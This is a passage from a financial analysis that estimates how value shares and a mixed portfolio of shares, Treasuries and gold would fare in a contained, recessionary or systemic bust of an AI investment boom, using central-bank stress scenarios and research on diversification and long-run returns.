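Actual returns show a similar pattern. A mixed portfolio with Russell's large value index and no trading along the way would have ended 2000–2002 about where it started and lost 21 per cent in 2008. In 2022 it would have lost almost 9 per cent, slightly more than value shares alone, because Treasuries fell 17 per cent.

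### If Treasuries fall too

An inflationary crisis could remove part of this protection. The table repeats the calculation for the mixed portfolio with lower returns on Treasuries.

| Return on Treasuries | Contained bust | Bust with recession | Systemic crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | −2.5% | −10% | −27% |
| 0% | −3.5% | −13% | −31% |
| −17%, as in 2022 | −6.9% | −16.4% | −34.4% |
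| *Value shares alone* | *−5%* | *−20%* | *−45%* |

Each 10-point drop in the bond return lowers the mixed portfolio's return by 2 points. In a systemic crisis, a repeat of the 2022 bond crash would reduce the portfolio's advantage over the index fund from 18 points to about 11. In a contained bust, the same crash would leave the mixed portfolio worse off than value shares alone.

An AI bust could push bond prices down. The Bank of England points out that investors expect AI to speed up economic growth, which would make government debts easier to bear. If they stopped expecting faster growth, they might demand higher yields from heavily indebted governments. In November the Bank reported that yields in several advanced economies were already near two-decade highs and that rising debt left governments less able to respond to a new shock.

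Treasury bills would make the result less dependent on inflation. With 20 per cent in bills earning 2 to 4 per cent, the mixed portfolio would lose 30 to 31 per cent in the systemic crisis whether or not long-term yields rose. The owner would give up more than 3 points of protection in a crisis like 2008 but lose about 4 points less in an inflationary one.

### How much the chance of a crisis matters

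Suppose an AI bust has begun and will either stay contained or become systemic. If p is the probability of a systemic crisis, then

expected loss = p × loss in a systemic crisis + (1 − p) × loss in a contained bust.

For value shares and a probability of 15 per cent, this is 0.15 × 45 + 0.85 × 5, or 11 per cent.

| Probability of a systemic crisis | Index fund | Value shares | Mixed portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
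| 5% | 21.3% | 7% | 3.7% |
| 15% | 23.8% | 11% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 17% | 9.9% |

The expected loss of 11 per cent is useful for comparing portfolios, but in this example the owner of value shares loses either 5 or 45 per cent. The average is little reassurance to someone who could not cope with losing 45 per cent.

Leaving out the recession also makes value shares look safer than they are. With a 50 per cent chance of a contained bust, 35 per cent of a recession and 15 per cent of a systemic crisis, the expected loss on value shares rises to about 16 per cent. The recession contributes 7 points of that and the systemic crisis slightly less.

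Nobody can estimate the probability of a systemic crisis precisely, mainly because there have been so few comparable cases. Jordà and colleagues counted 37 post-war recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone, and 7 of them came with a financial crisis. Even if all 37 were independent and resembled an AI bust, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying crisis rate would run from about 10 to 34 per cent. Over that range, the two-outcome calculation gives an expected loss on value shares of between 9 and 19 per cent.

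The true uncertainty is larger because the 37 cases were not independent and none involved AI data centres financed by private credit. The result also depends on which cases are used. Greenwood and colleagues found that a crisis followed about a third of the business-debt booms that occurred without a housing boom, but the United States had not met their threshold for such a boom in late 2026.

The odds also depend on what central banks and governments do after the bust begins. The Bank of England judged in November that the risk of several weaknesses causing trouble at once had increased. That makes a higher estimate of the odds more reasonable than it was a year earlier, but we can't tell from it how much higher the estimate should be.

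### Official and professional scenarios

Central banks usually examine what would happen in a crash rather than estimate how likely one is. The harshest recent scenario is in the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, which the Fed uses to check whether large banks could survive a severe recession. The scenario begins with an abrupt drop in investors' appetite for risk, not with a collapse in AI.

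| | Federal Reserve, 2026 | Bank of England, July 2026 | Oliver Wyman, equity case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | General loss of appetite for risk | Lower expectations for AI | Lower expectations for AI |
| American shares | −58% in three quarters | −45% in six quarters | A crash like the early 2000s |
| Rise in credit spreads | 4.7 points | 3.5 points | No figure |
| Economy | American GDP −4.6% | British GDP −2.2% | Significant recession |
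| Dollar | Rises 15% against the pound and euro | Falls persistently | No figure |

In the Federal Reserve's scenario, unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and inflation drops to 1 per cent. Two-thirds of the fall in share prices happens in the first quarter. The Fed sets the size of that fall using a guideline that makes it larger after a strong rise in the market, so it is not an estimate of what an AI bust would do.

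Long-term interest rates fall in this scenario, so Treasuries protect their owners, though less than in the previous year's test. The ten-year yield falls by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 points in the 2025 scenario (Federal Reserve, 2026). The price of a ten-year bond would rise by about 16 per cent instead of 31, while shares would fall by 58 per cent instead of 50.

The scenario has only one price path for all American shares. If value shares fell as far as the rest and gold stayed flat, the mixed portfolio would lose about 37 per cent, 10 percentage points more than in the systemic crisis above.

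*Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario* (Wolak, 2026) reports that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements. In the test, they lost $708 billion and their combined ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets fell from 12.8 per cent to a low of 11.2 per cent, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Finds Large Banks Can Manage "Severely Adverse Stress"*. Loans caused 89 per cent of the losses, so a share crash would hurt these banks mainly through the recession that followed. The result is reassuring about large banks, but the test does not cover the insurers and private-credit funds that hold much of the riskier AI debt.

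The Bank of England's AI scenario has no separate figure for value shares either, but we can estimate how far non-AI shares would have to fall on average to produce its total market fall of 45 per cent. If AI companies make up half the market and fall by 65 per cent, all other shares must fall by 25 per cent. If AI companies fall by 80 per cent, the others must still fall by 10 per cent. With the same 80 per cent fall in AI companies, the others would have to fall by 36 per cent to produce the Federal Reserve's total fall of 58 per cent.

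The dollar rises in the Federal Reserve's scenario and falls in the Bank of England's, which changes the losses of foreign owners. In the Federal Reserve's scenario, a British investor in American shares would lose about 52 per cent in pounds, because the stronger dollar offsets part of the fall in share prices. The Bank of England's scenario has a milder crash, but the same investor would lose almost as much, about 50 per cent, if the dollar fell by an assumed 10 per cent.

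Oliver Wyman estimated in January 2026 that a share crash like the one after 2000 would destroy about $33 trillion, more than a year of American GDP. It reckons that after the earlier crash, unemployment took 47 months to return to its previous level and the S&P 500 took seven years to recover. Its debt scenario adds a wave of defaults, but it does not estimate the losses from them separately. It supposes that half of the more than $6 trillion in AI investment by 2030 could be borrowed, including over $1 trillion from private credit.

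Oliver Wyman advises financial institutions to test how they would fare if share prices fell by 30, 40 or 50 per cent. If value shares fell as far as the market while Treasuries and gold stayed flat, the mixed portfolio would lose 21, 28 or 35 per cent.

### An owner who must sell and one who can wait

A portfolio that falls 45 per cent must gain 82 per cent to recover. Its owner may eventually get that gain, but only if they can wait rather than sell at the bottom.

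Suppose two people each have $100,000 in value shares, which fall to $55,000 and later return to their old price. One sells nothing and ends with $100,000. The other loses a job and has to sell $30,000 of shares at the bottom, more than half of what is left. The remaining $25,000 grows back to only about $45,000. Even counting the $30,000 from the sale, the second owner is permanently almost $25,000 worse off.

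The mixed portfolio changes this outcome more than its smaller loss suggests, because its owner can choose what to sell.

| After withdrawing $30,000 at the bottom | Left at the bottom | Left after value shares recover |
|---|---|---|
| Value shares only | $25,000 | $45,500 |
| Mixed, Treasuries +20% | $43,000 | $74,500 |
| Mixed, Treasuries −17% | $35,600 | $64,700 |

In the second row, Treasuries and gold are worth $34,500 at the bottom, so the owner doesn't have to sell any shares. In the third row, they cover all but $2,900 of the withdrawal. (The table assumes that Treasuries and gold do not change in price after the bottom.)

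A loan can force a sale even if the owner needs no cash. Suppose someone buys $100,000 of value shares, half of them with a margin loan, and the broker sells everything after the price falls by a third. The owner is left with about $16,700 of the original $50,000, and a complete recovery the following month would not help. For this owner, the lowest price during the year matters more than the price at the end of it, and a few days of forced selling by other investors may cause the loss.

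Research on diversifying across countries supports the case for patience. *International Diversification* (Asness, Ilmanen and Villalon, 2023) updated a 2011 study by Asness, Israelov and Liew. It compared the worst inflation-adjusted returns in each of 22 national share markets from 1950 to 2022 with the worst returns on an equal mix of all 22. Over a few months, the mix's worst losses were almost as large as a typical single country's. Over periods of about two years or more, its worst returns were much better.

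Panic can pull all markets down together for a while, but over several years a country's returns depend more on its own economy and companies. The same reasoning could apply to a sound value company whose shares fell because other investors needed cash. The study did not test value shares, though. It covers 22 countries, but its 73 years of data contain only seven separate decades, which limits its evidence on long periods. All three researchers work for AQR, an investment firm.

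Diversification can lower an investor's returns for decades before it helps. From 1990 to 2022, American shares beat those of other developed countries by 4.6 percentage points a year, after removing currency effects. Asness and colleagues attribute most of this gap to American shares becoming more expensive relative to foreign shares, which they do not expect to happen again. Without that change, they estimate, the gap would have been 1.2 points a year, too small to distinguish from chance.

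The main objection to waiting out a downturn is that some markets have taken decades to recover. Japan had the world's largest share market at the end of 1989. Over the next 30 years, its shares lost 9 per cent, or 21 per cent after inflation (*Stocks for the Long Run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty, 2021).

The study used a combined total of about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and closed stock exchanges that many earlier studies had left out. It simulated 30-year investments by repeatedly drawing returns from these records. An investor in a single country's market had a 12.1 per cent chance of losing money after inflation, and in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, $1 shrank to 47 cents or less. When the simulations used only American data, the chance of a loss was 1.2 per cent.

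The two studies are compatible because Anarkulova and colleagues simulated investing in one country at a time, and international diversification is meant to reduce the risk of doing that. Their results are still a warning for someone who owns only American value shares. The Bank of England found in July that American shares, judged by their average earnings over ten years, offered an unusually small extra return over bonds. Even without the 30 leading AI-related shares, the extra return was around its lowest since 2007, so a slow recovery could affect much more than the AI sector.
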